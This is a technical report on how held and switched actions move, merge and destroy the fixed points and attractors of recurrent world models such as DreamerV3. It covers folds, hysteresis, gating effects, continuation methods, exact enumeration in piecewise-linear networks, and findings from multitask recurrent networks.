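# How actions change the fixed points and attractors of recurrent world models

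## Recurrent world models and what a fixed point means when actions drive them

A world model is a learned model that predicts an environment's next state or observation from the past and from the action an agent chooses. It works as an internal simulator. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, describes agents that rehearse possible futures inside such a model, which spares them trials that would be slow, expensive or unsafe in the real world. Many world models are recurrent: they carry a vector from step to step, the hidden state x, and update it once per action,

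x[t+1] = f(x[t], u[t]).

Here f is the update map and u is the external input, which in a world model is mainly the action.

The fixed points of a recurrent world model depend on the actions it receives, whereas a system with no input has a single set of them. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this dependence. An input sequence turns the single function f into a sequence of different maps, one per time step, so a state that is fixed under one action may move under the next. The questions are then where the hidden state settles under a given action sequence and which actions could dislodge it.

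### The recurrent state-space model

The best-known recurrent design is the recurrent state-space model. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for PlaNet, an agent that planned from camera images. The model's state has a random part because a purely deterministic network cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its errors. It also has a deterministic part because a purely random network has trouble retaining information for more than a few steps.

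The Dreamer agents inherited the design. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, give the version in DreamerV3, the third generation. Write h for the deterministic part, z for the random part (the latent variable), a for the action and o for the observation. Then:

- recurrent update: h[t+1] = f(h[t], z[t], a[t])
- encoder, when an observation is available: z[t] ~ q(z[t] | h[t], o[t])
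- dynamics predictor, when none is: z[t] ~ p(z[t] | h[t])

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". Other networks use h and z to predict the reward, the end of the episode and the image, but their outputs are not fed back into the update, so they don't affect how the state evolves. When the agent acts in the real environment, observations enter through the encoder at every step. When it imagines, the predictor supplies z and only the actions come from outside.

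In DreamerV3 the function f is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that mixes the old state with a proposed new one. In its standard form,

h[t+1] = (1 − g) ⊙ h[t] + g ⊙ c,

where c is the proposal, g is a vector of gate values between 0 and 1, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and both c and g depend on h[t], z[t] and a[t].

Not all newer members of the family are recurrent in this sense. Dreamer 4, presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), predicts with a transformer, a network that looks back over earlier steps directly. The GRU version is still in use. *ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) builds on it for agents that learn a series of tasks, and *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests DreamerV3 as the recurrent design alongside a transformer and a structured state-space model.

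### Definitions with the input held

Holding the input at one value turns the update map into a system without input, called the held-input map. For example, if a single-unit network follows x[t+1] = tanh(2x[t] + u), its held-input map at u = 0 sends x to tanh(2x).

A fixed point is a state x̄ that the network's update leaves unchanged when the input u is held constant, so x̄ = f(x̄, u). With u = 0, the one-unit network has three fixed points, at −0.958, 0 and 0.958. With u = 1, it has only one, at 0.995. The phrase "the fixed points of the network" is therefore incomplete unless the input is also given.

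Whether nearby states return to a fixed point depends on the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to the hidden state. A small displacement δ becomes roughly Jδ one step later. If every eigenvalue of J has absolute value below one, small displacements shrink to zero and the fixed point is stable. If any eigenvalue has absolute value above one, the fixed point is unstable. An unstable fixed point that also has eigenvalues with absolute value below one is a saddle, which nearby states approach along some directions and move away from along others. In the example, J is the slope 2(1 − x̄²). It equals 2 at the middle fixed point, which is unstable, and 0.17 at the outer two, which are stable.

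The action affects a fixed point's stability as well as its position. For the leaky networks that Ceni and colleagues study, without output feedback, the Jacobian is J = (1 − α)I + αSW, where α sets the speed of the update, I is the identity matrix, W holds the recurrent weights, and S is a diagonal matrix with the slope of each unit's activation function. The input affects J through those slopes. In the one-unit network, moving u from 0 to 1 shifts the upper fixed point only from 0.958 to 0.995, but J there drops from 0.17 to 0.02.

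An attractor is a state or set of states that nearby trajectories approach. It need not be a fixed point. For example, the map that sends x to tanh(−2x) has an attractor consisting of two states, 0.958 and −0.958, and the map alternates between them. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states whose trajectories approach it. With u = 0, every positive starting state in the one-unit network is in the basin of 0.958.

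A slow point is a state that moves very little, but still moves, when the map is applied with its input held constant. At u = 0.55 the one-unit network has no fixed point on the negative side, but near x = −0.72 the state moves by less than 0.01 per step. Over a short rollout, this looks the same as a fixed point. Slow points can easily occur in a GRU. Its update can be written as h[t+1] − h[t] = g ⊙ (c − h[t]), where g contains the gate values and c is the proposed state. If no gate is exactly zero, the state is fixed only where it equals c, but nearly closed gates can make it almost stationary anywhere.

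### How researchers search for fixed points

In a network with thousands of units no one can solve x̄ = f(x̄, u) by hand. Running the network forward finds attractors but misses the saddles, which often mark the border between two basins. In 2013 Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed minimising a measure of speed instead. They worked in continuous time. For a step-by-step update the same quantity is

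q(x) = ½ |f(x, u) − x|²,

half the squared length of the move the state is about to make. It is zero at fixed points of every kind, stable or not. The gradient of q is (J − I)ᵀ(f(x, u) − x), which vanishes in two situations. Either the state does not move, or J has an eigenvalue of exactly one and the move lies in the direction that J − I transposed sends to zero. A minimum of the second sort, with q small but positive, is a slow point.

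Because q has many minima, the search starts from many states, usually taken from the network's trajectories as it performs its task. For a 1,000-unit network that stored three bits, Sussillo and Barak started from 600 states and found 26 fixed points, eight of which were attractors, one for each memory. The method does not guarantee that every fixed point is found. *FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) provides a software toolbox for the search. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) note that even after a successful search, it is difficult to choose which fixed point to approximate the dynamics around.

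For this report, the more serious restriction is that the input u stays constant during each search. Sussillo and Barak trained a second network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input selecting the frequency. They had to use the matching input value in q for each search, and each fixed point they found existed only under its own input. They left inputs that vary during the analysis as a possible extension. Recent work mostly uses one input value or a few. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) looks for slow points during a memory delay, under a constant input. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026), which is about world models, defines its equilibrium at zero input.

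Repeating the search at each step can still be informative. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) does so for an image classifier that updates its state over a series of ticks. With the input frozen at its value for each tick, iteration converged in 3,055 of 3,072 cases. The largest eigenvalue at the fixed points had a median magnitude of 0.15, so the state covered most of the distance to the fixed point in one update. As the input changed, the fixed point moved and the state followed one tick behind. This is close to the best case, because with eigenvalues near one the state would lag far behind the fixed point, which would then be a poor guide to where the state is.

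### The sampled latent is a second input

In a Dreamer-style model, the input still varies when the action is held fixed. The full input is the pair u = (z, a), and z changes at random from step to step, with probabilities that depend on h. The model in Alyahya et al. has 32 latent units with 32 classes each, which allows 32³² combinations, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, for every action. Running a fixed-point search for each input value is infeasible, so an analyst has to decide how to handle z.

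The simplest choice is to hold the latent z and the action constant, so that all the definitions above apply unchanged. However, this removes the link between z and h. The search may return a fixed point at which the predictor gives the chosen z almost no chance of occurring, and then the model will practically never stay there. Computing that probability at the fixed point is worthwhile and takes little compute.

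Another option is to replace z with its mean or its most likely value, m(h). The held-action map becomes f(h, m(h), a), and its Jacobian gains a term for how m changes with h. This preserves z's dependence on h but discards the alternative futures that Hafner and colleagues added the random part to capture. If a door is equally likely to be open or shut, the mean is a half-open door. With categorical latents, the mean is a blend of classes that the GRU never received in training. The most likely value avoids the blend, but it jumps whenever a different class becomes most likely. These jumps make the map discontinuous, and a derivative-based search can fail there. Neither version includes the random draws of z that can push the state out of a basin.

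Finally, z can range over a set, so that a claim has to hold for every value in it. Each state then has a set of possible next states, and a region that trajectories cannot leave replaces the fixed point. This makes the bounds looser, and two groups working on camera-based controllers disagree about whether to accept that. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue that a latent without physical meaning needs wide bounds, which admit images no camera would produce. They removed the latent, and their bounds on how safely the system behaves were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with an image generator that kept one. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, respond that a deterministic model has no variation left to bound. They kept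 a few latents tied to physical quantities such as lighting, and let them range over a box independently at every step.

Both groups' models draw an image from a known physical state and carry no hidden state, so their numbers do not transfer to a GRU, but the objection still applies. Dreamer's latents have no assigned physical meaning, and Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into DreamerV3's latent probabilities, so no class ever has probability zero. With 32 classes, each has a probability of at least 0.01/32 at every step. The set of possible values of z therefore contains all 32³² combinations. Making it smaller requires discarding unlikely values, and the result then holds with some probability instead of always. Still, letting z range over a set is the only one of these options that can give a guarantee, since the other two only give a rough picture of the dynamics.

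### Which action sequences count

A claim such as "the state never leaves this region" needs a defined set of action sequences to which it applies, called the admissible sequences. The largest possible set contains every sequence that the action set allows. DreamerV3's version of *Minecraft* has 25 actions, so there are about 2.3 × 10²² sequences of length 16, the model's prediction horizon. Only 25 of these repeat a single action throughout.

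Random testing will not find those 25 either. Hafner and colleagues note that breaking a block in the unmodified game requires holding a button for hundreds of steps, and that a policy choosing uniformly among 25 actions would hold it for 400 steps in a row with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. They made the blocks break faster. Fixed-point searches and random rollouts therefore examine very different parts of the same space.

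A narrower choice limits how many times in a row an action repeats. A minimum gives the state time to approach the current attractor before the action changes, and a maximum keeps the state from reaching it. These limits should specify whether they count environment steps or model updates. PlaNet repeats each action several times in the environment, but its model updates once for the whole block, so the model's input need not repeat. In the *Minecraft* setup, the jump key stays down for 200 milliseconds, or four game steps, but the model receives four jumps only if the software passes on the executed action instead of the chosen one.

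Limiting how many times an action can repeat can also fail to keep the state from switching attractors. Suppose the one-unit network starts at −0.958 and the allowed inputs are 0 and 1. Three 1s in a row move the state to 0.16, and 0s then take it to the attractor at 0.958. After only two 1s, a run of 0s returns it to −0.958. But a limit of two 1s in a row doesn't prevent the switch, because the sequence 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 stays within the limit and ends at 0.28, from which 0s also lead to 0.958.

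The narrowest choice is the set of sequences that one fixed policy produces. If the policy is a function π of the model's state, and m(h) stands in for the latent, then imagination follows the map that sends h to f(h, m(h), π(h, m(h))). This map has no external input, so fixed points, basins and stability regain their ordinary meaning, although the Jacobian now includes the policy's response to a displacement. The results hold only for that policy. DreamerV3's policy also samples its actions, with the same 1% uniform share when actions are discrete, so strictly it can produce every sequence. The input-free map describes a deterministic policy, such as one that always takes its most likely action.

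The choice matters for safety because proofs about learned models often use a simplified copy of the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should build a symbolic abstraction for verification alongside their predictive model. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) divides a learned latent space into finitely many regions and treats everything outside the modelled domain as unsafe. Proving that unsafe states are unreachable then means showing that no sequence of possible moves between regions leads to them.

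Such a summary of the one-unit network, built by holding only u = 0, has two resting states, one negative and one positive, with no path between them. If positive states are unsafe, the summary implies that a network starting in the negative state stays safe, but three inputs of u = 1 in a row move it to a positive state. The same failure can occur in a large model whenever an untested action sequence creates an attractor that the summary lacks, removes one that it includes, or pushes the state out of a basin marked as closed in the summary. The summary can include extra paths, since they can only make a safe model look unsafe, but it must not omit any real ones. Ensuring this requires bounding f over a whole region of hidden states and every admissible input.

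## How fixed points move, merge and vanish as a held action changes

Suppose an agent holds one action until the hidden state settles, and then switches to a slightly different action and holds that. Usually the fixed point shifts a little and nothing else happens. To find the size of the shift, treat the held input u as a parameter and differentiate both sides of x̄ = f(x̄, u). The right-hand side changes for two reasons, because u changes and because x̄ moves:

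dx̄/du = J (dx̄/du) + D_u f.

Here J is the Jacobian with respect to the hidden state, as before, and D_u f holds the derivatives with respect to the input. Solving for the shift gives

dx̄/du = (I − J)⁻¹ D_u f.

If the input pushes the state along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ, the fixed point moves by 1/(1 − λ) times the push. That factor is 10 for λ = 0.9, 100 for λ = 0.99, and 0.53 for λ = −0.9.

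The formula fails when J has an eigenvalue of 1, because I − J then has no inverse. If no eigenvalue equals 1, a smooth update map keeps its fixed point under any small enough change of input. If an eigenvalue leaves the unit circle at another point, such as −1, the fixed point loses its stability but still exists and moves as the input changes. So if f is smooth and the state stays bounded, as in a tanh network or a GRU, fixed points can appear or disappear only where an eigenvalue equals 1.

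### Four bifurcations and their eigenvalues

In a fold, two fixed points approach each other, then merge and vanish as an eigenvalue reaches +1. In the simplest case, one is stable and the other is a saddle. The gap between them shrinks as the square root of the change in u left before they merge, so they move fastest near the end.

A pitchfork also has an eigenvalue of +1, but it needs a symmetry. The map tanh(wx), for example, is symmetric between x and −x. As w rises past 1, its fixed point at zero becomes unstable and two stable ones split off on either side. Farrell, Beentjes and Birkisson (2016), in *The computation of disconnected bifurcation diagrams*, point out that a small perturbation destroys a pitchfork. With an input of u = 0.01, the original fixed point moves smoothly upwards as w rises, and the other two appear separately in a fold at w ≈ 1.06. Actions usually add something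 to each unit's input, which breaks this kind of symmetry, so we should expect folds in a world model.

Period doubling occurs when an eigenvalue reaches −1. The state overshoots the fixed point at every step, and beyond the threshold it alternates between two values. *Microscopic instability in recurrent neural networks* (2015) gives an example in the average activity of a large network, where stronger average connections lead to a pitchfork and sufficiently negative ones lead to an alternation. A held input can stop such an alternation. For example, the map tanh(−2x + u) alternates at u = 0, but its slope at the fixed point x̄ is −2(1 − x̄²), which reaches −1 at x̄ = ±0.707. This happens at u = ±2.30, and the unit settles under any input of larger magnitude.

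A Neimark–Sacker bifurcation occurs when a pair of complex eigenvalues reaches the unit circle. The state then spirals away from the fixed point and usually settles onto a closed loop around it. *Input Space Bifurcation Manifolds of RNNs* (Haschke and Steil, 2004) uses two tanh units with self-weights of 0.7 and cross-weights of −1.1 and 1.1. With no input, the eigenvalues at the origin are 0.7 ± 1.1i, with magnitude 1.30, and the units oscillate with a period of about six steps. An input moves the fixed point to where the tanh curves are flatter, which shrinks the eigenvalues. Along one direction in input space, the oscillation stops at about u = (0.72, −0.34).

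### The single tanh unit in full

Take x[t+1] = tanh(w x[t] + u) with w above 1. No formula gives x̄ for a chosen u, but the reverse is easy:

u = atanh(x̄) − w x̄.

The folds are where this curve turns round, that is, where du/dx̄ = 1/(1 − x̄²) − w is zero. Hence x̄ = ±√(1 − 1/w), and the slope of the map, w(1 − x̄²), equals 1 there, as it must. Putting these values back into the formula for u gives the thresholds:

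| w | x̄ at the folds | u at the folds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | ±0.302 | ∓0.020 |
| 1.5 | ±0.577 | ∓0.2075 |
| 1.75 | ±0.655 | ∓0.362 |
| 2 | ±0.707 | ∓0.533 |
| 3 | ±0.816 | ∓1.303 |

The bifurcation diagram for w = 1.5, with u on the horizontal axis and x̄ on the vertical, is a stretched S. The stable lower branch starts near x̄ = −1 at the far left and rises gently to u = 0.2075, x̄ = −0.577. There the curve turns back to the left and climbs through the origin as an unstable branch. At u = −0.2075, x̄ = 0.577 it turns right again and continues as a stable branch towards x̄ = 1. There are three fixed points when u is between −0.2075 and 0.2075, and only one when u is outside that range.

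The movement formula shows that the upper fixed point becomes more sensitive to u as u falls. At u = 0 it sits at 0.859 and moves at a rate of 0.43 per unit of input. The rate rises to 4.4 at u = −0.2, where the fixed point is at 0.649, and to 18 at u = −0.207. The unstable fixed point in the middle moves in the opposite direction, with a rate of −2 at u = 0, so a positive action lowers the border between the basins and makes the upper one larger.

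If u rises slowly from −0.5, the state stays on the lower branch until u reaches 0.2075, then climbs to 0.920. If u then falls, the state doesn't return to the lower branch until u reaches −0.2075. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules* (2016) shows it in a similar unit by sweeping the bias up and down, each time starting from the last state reached.

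Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the same kind of diagram for a unit with a recurrent weight of 5, and conclude that crossing a bifurcation is neither necessary nor sufficient for training gradients to explode. Similarly, an action doesn't have to cross a bifurcation to have a large effect on the state, and crossing one doesn't guarantee a large effect. With w = 1.5, raising u from 0 to 0.25 destroys the lower attractor, but a network resting at the upper one only moves from 0.859 to 0.928. Lowering u from 0 to −0.15 crosses no bifurcation, but it raises the boundary between the basins from 0 to 0.324, so a state of 0.3 that would have moved to the upper attractor now moves to the lower one.

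*On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (2024) proves that, under any held input, low fixed points stay at or below the lower fold position and high ones stay at or above the upper. For w = 1.5, the labels "below −0.577", "between" and "above 0.577" therefore work under every action. The result extends to chains of tanh units in which each unit receives connections only from itself and earlier units, provided all self-weights are positive. Such a chain always converges when an input repeats, so no held action can make it oscillate.

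### What a gate changes

A GRU's update gate g mixes the old state h with a proposal c, so unless a gate is fully closed, the fixed points lie where h = c. As Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020) note in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, the update gate therefore does not affect where the fixed points are.

It has no influence on where the folds are either. Write G for the diagonal matrix of gate values and C for the derivative of c with respect to h. Differentiating the update gives I − G + GC, plus a term from the gate's own derivative. That extra term is a multiple of c − h, so at a fixed point it is zero, and Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2020), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, find the same cancellation in a continuous-time model. What remains is

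J − I = G(C − I), and so det(J − I) = det(G) det(C − I).

Because no gate value is zero, J has an eigenvalue of 1 exactly when C does. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) proves a special case of this for a unit that mixes its old state with tanh(Ux + ah), where the pitchfork bifurcation occurs at a = 1 for any mixing proportion.

The gate also cancels out of the movement formula, which becomes dh̄/du = (I − C)⁻¹ D_u c. So if an eigenvalue of 0.99 in a GRU comes from C, small changes in the action move the fixed point a long way. If it comes from a gate of 0.01, the fixed point may hardly move, but the state takes a long time to reach it.

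Lowering the gates can stop an oscillation without moving the fixed point. If all gates have the same value g, an eigenvalue λ of C becomes 1 − g + gλ in J, so a smaller g brings it closer to 1. The alternating map tanh(−2x) has λ = −2 at the origin, and it stops alternating when the gate is below 2/3. The oscillating pair from Haschke and Steil settles when the gate is below 0.46.

*Gated Recurrent Units Viewed Through the Lens of Continuous Time Dynamical Systems* (Jordan, Sokół and Park, 2021) leaves the update gate out of its theoretical analysis, on the grounds that a positive factor can't change the topology of the dynamics. This is correct for a single unit but can fail for two units with unequal gates, even in continuous time. Suppose the first unit receives 1.5 times its own state minus the second unit's state, the second receives the first unit's state, and both sums pass through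 tanh. With both gates at 0.2, the origin is stable, with eigenvalues of size 0.96. Opening the first gate to 0.9 raises their size to 1.16, so the state spirals outwards. An action that feeds only into the gates can therefore destabilise a fixed point without moving it.

Can and colleagues found that the update gate does not affect whether a fixed point is stable, but their result is for very large networks with random weights. In such networks, the eigenvalues fill a region that first touches the unit circle at +1, where the gate makes no difference. Training gives weights more structure, so the result may not hold for a trained world model and should be checked in each one.

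A nearly closed gate can make the fixed-point search accept states that are not fixed points. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (2018) uses a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on the speed measure q, for networks without gates. In a single GRU unit with a gate of 0.001, the same tolerance would accept any state within 1.41 of its proposal, even though states and proposals only range from −1 to 1. Searching for zeros of c(h, u) − h instead avoids this, because that difference is not multiplied by the gate. Jordan and colleagues add that with finite precision the movement can become too small for the computer to represent, and the state then actually stops.

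The reset gate does change the fixed points, because it scales the old state inside the proposal. In a single unit with recurrent weight 2, an action that sets the reset gate to 0.9 leaves an effective weight of 1.8, and two stable states are possible. An action that sets the gate to 0.4 leaves an effective weight of 0.8. Because this is below 1, the unit has only one fixed point, whatever other input it receives. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that in large random networks with a closely related gate, the output gate, a constant input can push a stable system abruptly into strong chaos, whereas in networks without gates inputs tend to make the dynamics less chaotic.

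### The repertoire of one and two gated units

Jordan and colleagues catalogued the dynamics of very small GRUs without input. A constant input has the same effect as a change of bias, as Can and colleagues note, so the catalogue also covers held actions. A GRU with one unit has only three possible arrangements of fixed points: a single stable point, two stable points with an unstable one between them, and the borderline case at the fold.

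They found up to 11 fixed points with two units, five of them stable, but at most four stable ones without the reset gate. They also found oscillations. In one family, the recurrent weights rotate the state by an angle α and multiply it by 3, a factor that a half-open reset gate reduces to 1.5. In continuous time, this system has a stable fixed point at α = 60°, and oscillation starts when α falls to about 48°. But a real GRU updates in discrete steps, and their size affects stability. With the update gate half open, the eigenvalues reach the unit circle when α falls to 75.5°, so the fixed point is already unstable at 60°.

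In another of their examples, they vary the bias of the second unit, which here can stand for the held action. At 0.051 the system has a stable fixed point, and at 0.0535 it oscillates. At 0.054085 the growing loop collides with a saddle in a homoclinic bifurcation, and by 0.0542 the oscillation is gone. This bifurcation can't be detected from the eigenvalues at any fixed point. The whole sequence takes place within an input change of 0.0032, so a coarse scan over actions could easily miss the oscillation.

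Jordan and colleagues tried to train a network of two units to hold a ring of fixed points, a structure suited to remembering a direction, but the trained network had a few separate fixed points instead. Larger networks approximated the ring better.

### Following a fixed point through a fold

In a larger network, one has to trace the branches numerically, which is called continuation. A simple method is to change u slightly, predict the new fixed point from the movement formula, and correct the prediction with Newton's method. This fails at a fold, because the branch turns back and there is no nearby fixed point beyond the threshold. The matrix J − I, which Newton's method has to invert, also becomes singular at the fold.

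Arclength continuation gets round this by using s, the distance travelled along the branch, as the parameter. Both x and u are then unknowns. For a single input parameter it works like this:

1. Find one fixed point under a known action.
2. Compute the direction of the branch, a unit vector (p, r) with (J − I)p + r D_u f = 0. The vector p is the change in state and r the change in input. Choose the sign that continues forwards.
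3. Step a distance Δs in that direction.
4. Correct x and u together with Newton's method, requiring f(x, u) = x and also p·(x − x_old) + r(u − u_old) = Δs.
5. Compute the eigenvalues, shorten the step if the correction was difficult, and repeat.

At a fold, r passes through zero and changes sign, so the method continues along the other half of the branch. For the tanh unit with w = 1.5, the ordinary Newton step would divide by zero at the fold, but the enlarged system's matrix, with rows (0, 0.667) and (1, 0), is invertible. Established programs such as AUTO, MATCONT and COCO do this automatically, and *Bifurcation curve detection with deflation for multiparametric PDEs* (2026) lists all three as robust tools.

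Continuation finds only the fixed points connected to its starting point. For the tanh unit with u as the parameter, it misses nothing, because the S is a single curve. But if u is fixed at 0.01 and w varies instead, as it might when an action works through a reset gate, continuation from w = 0.5 follows one fixed point smoothly up to w = 2 and never meets a bifurcation. It misses the other two fixed points, one of which is an attractor. Farrell and colleagues add that the usual test for a bifurcation, a change in the sign of a determinant, also fails when an even number of eigenvalues cross together, because the sign then stays the same.

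Their remedy is deflation. After finding a solution x*, they multiply the equation by 1/|x − x*|² + 1. The factor blows up at x*, so Newton's method can't converge there again, and a second run from the same starting point may reach a different solution. Repeating this at every parameter value can uncover disconnected branches, but it can't show that none are left. *Computing stationary solutions of the two-dimensional Gross-Pitaevskii equation with Deflated continuation* (2016), an application in physics, had to add starting guesses from a simpler linear problem to find several solutions that deflation alone had missed.

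In *Global continuation as a complement to traditional continuation and bifurcation analysis*, Datseris, Morr and colleagues (2026) run a system from many starting states at each parameter value, record where the runs end up, and match the attractors with those at the previous value. They tried this on echo state networks, which are recurrent networks in which only the output is trained. The networks had 500 units and had to remember two bits, and the parameter was the overall strength of the recurrent weights. Errors were lowest where the network had exactly four attractors, all fixed points with basins of similar size, and where inputs could switch the network between them neither too easily nor too rarely.

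The held action can be used as the parameter instead. The method doesn't find unstable fixed points, and its chance of finding an attractor depends on how much of the sampled region lies in that attractor's basin. It can also misclassify a long stay near a ghost, the slow region left by a fold, as an attractor. Datseris and colleagues recommend combining the method with ordinary continuation, and used the attractors they found by sampling as starting points for it. That order seems sensible for a world model, since continuation can't follow an attractor until it has been found.

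### Bifurcation surfaces in the space of inputs

Following one branch while changing one input covers only a single line through the input space, which may have many dimensions. For networks of the form x[t+1] = tanh(Wx[t] + u), Haschke and Steil compute the whole set of inputs u at which a bifurcation occurs. With n units and n inputs, this set is a surface of dimension n − 1.

Their method generalises the trick used for the single unit. The Jacobian depends on the input only through the slopes of the tanh curves, and at a fixed point the slope of unit i is ψᵢ = 1 − x̄ᵢ². So they first solve the bifurcation condition for the slopes:

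- fold: det(J − I) = 0
- period doubling: det(J + I) = 0
- Neimark–Sacker: two complex eigenvalues whose product is 1

In a two-unit network, the last condition is ψ₁ψ₂ det(W) = 1, as long as the eigenvalues are complex. Each set of slopes then gives fixed points, and each fixed point gives an input u = atanh(x̄) − Wx̄.

The complexity comes from the second step. A slope of ψᵢ fits both x̄ᵢ = ±√(1 − ψᵢ), so each surface in the space of slopes becomes up to 2ⁿ pieces in the space of inputs. For the single unit, these pieces are the two folds. Haschke and Steil consider the complete picture impractical beyond three units.

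A world model usually has far fewer action dimensions than hidden units, so its actions reach only a low-dimensional slice of the input space. Haschke and Steil warn that this slice is still complicated because the bifurcation condition involves every unit. However, for any given fixed point of an additive tanh network, their formulas give the input that produces it and show how close its eigenvalues are to a bifurcation threshold, with little computation. In a GRU, the action also enters the gates, so this simple inversion from fixed point to input no longer works.

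### Exact enumeration in piecewise-linear networks

None of the methods so far can certify that it has found every fixed point of a large network. For one class of networks that is possible in principle. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, study networks of the form

z[t+1] = Az[t] + W max(z[t], 0) + Bu + b,

where max(z, 0) replaces negative entries by zero. Once the sign of every entry is known, the update is linear. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each positive entry and a 0 for each of the others. The only candidate for a fixed point with those signs is

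z̄ = (I − A − WD)⁻¹(Bu + b),

provided the inverse exists. If z̄ really has the assumed signs, it is a fixed point, and otherwise one discards it. A network with M units has 2ᴹ sign patterns, and checking them all gives a complete list. That means about a million linear solves for 20 units and a billion for 30.

Within one sign pattern, the fixed point z̄ is a linear function of the held action u, so it has the right signs when u satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Solving them shows exactly which actions in a continuous range give a fixed point with that pattern. The fixed point's eigenvalues are the same for all of these actions.

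In a piecewise-linear model, two fixed points can merge and vanish without an eigenvalue approaching 1. For example, suppose a single unit under a held action u has next state 0.5z + u for negative z and 1.5z + u for positive z. At u = −0.1 it has a stable fixed point at −0.2 and an unstable one at 0.2. As u rises to zero, they meet at the kink and vanish, but their slopes, which are the eigenvalues in this one-dimensional case, stay at 0.5 and 1.5. This is called a border-collision bifurcation. It can be anticipated from the fixed points' distance to the kink, but not from their eigenvalues.

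To avoid checking every pattern, Eisenmann and colleagues start from a random one and solve for the candidate fixed point. If its signs don't match the pattern, they try those signs next. The search also finds cycles, and in practice it is far faster than checking every pattern. In a model of a nerve cell with 2²⁰ linear regions, it found a 39-step cycle that corresponds to the cell's firing. But the search can finish without finding every fixed point and cycle. Their guarantee of linear running time requires the norms of A and W to sum to less than 1. Under that condition, the update brings any two states closer together, so there is only one fixed point to find.

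### When the actions are discrete

A robot's motor command can take any value in a range, so a policy can hold an input right at a fold. But world models usually encode discrete actions, such as "jump" and "attack", as one-hot vectors, with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 elsewhere. An analyst can blend two of these vectors, weighting one by 1 − s and the other by s, and follow the fixed points as s goes from 0 to 1. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) does this with a cue that separates the memory and response phases of a task. If the cue or action is always fully on or off, however, the network never receives the intermediate values, and in most cases it never trained on them.

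The blend can still explain why two actions have different attractors. For the tanh unit with w = 1.5, the actions u = −0.3 and u = 0.3 each have one fixed point, at opposite ends of the S-shaped curve, and the folds at u = ±0.2075 account for the difference. The running network never passes through those folds, because changing the action replaces one map with the other at once. The state then starts moving towards the new attractor.

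A blend can also mislead about which attractors correspond. In the tanh unit, one can start from the upper attractor at w = 1.5 and u = 0, raise u slightly, lower w to 0.5, lower u to a small negative value, and then return w to 1.5 and finally u to 0. The fixed point moves smoothly, with no fold, and ends up as the lower attractor. Whether two attractors count as "the same" therefore depends on the path between the actions, and with one-hot actions the analyst has to make up that path.

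For discrete actions, it is more direct to find the attractors under each action separately, then check which basin of action B contains each attractor of action A. DreamerV3's *Minecraft* setup has 25 actions, which gives 25 held-input maps and 600 ordered pairs of different actions. Each check shows where the state ends up if the action switches from A to B after the state has settled under A.

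## What held-input studies of trained networks have found

Held-input analysis works best in a network whose inputs stay constant for a while and then jump to new values. Neuroscientists train such networks on small laboratory tasks, and several groups have examined how their fixed points change with the input. These networks are not world models, because they produce a response instead of predicting an observation. But their inputs change the update map in the same way as actions do, and they are small enough to search thoroughly for fixed points.

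### A ring of fixed points that turns

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained networks on up to 15 tasks of this kind in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. In one task, MemoryPro, the network receives a direction on a circle and has to store it through a delay and then output it. A fixation input stays at 1 until the response period and then drops to 0, and a one-hot rule input indicates the task. Apart from noise, each period of a trial therefore has its own constant input and its own held-input map.

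They first trained a 256-unit network on MemoryPro alone. With the input held at its memory-period value, they found a ring of fixed points, each representing a stimulus direction, and another fixed point at the centre. The state stayed at the centre until the stimulus drove it outwards to a point that depended on the direction. When the stimulus ended, the state moved to the matching part of the ring. The response period also had a ring, but at a different angle, which allowed the output weights to decode the direction.

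To see how the two rings were related, they blended the inputs from the two periods in steps of 0.05 and searched for fixed points at each step. Only the fixation input differs between the periods, so blending amounted to lowering that input from 1 to 0. They found an approximate ring at every step, and it rotated smoothly from an orientation that does not affect the output to one that does. They concluded that the network uses a single ring in both periods.

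Driscoll and colleagues accepted approximate fixed points with a speed measure q between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻³. At the upper end of that range, the state still moves by about 0.045 per step, so some of these points may only be slow points.

They also tested whether the network relies on these structures. In a network that had learned all 15 tasks, they silenced a cluster of units that was especially active during delayed responses. The ring no longer turned towards the output, and performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. This is stronger evidence than finding the ring, because a network could contain a ring that it doesn't use.

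In another experiment, researchers trained a network on a few tasks, froze its recurrent weights, and then trained only the input vector for a new task's rule. If the earlier tasks contained the components the new task needed, the network learned it quickly. If a component was missing, learning was slow and unreliable, but the new vector could still make the network use a fixed point unlike the one it used under the earlier rule. Adding an action to a world model could likewise change its attractors without changing the recurrent weights.

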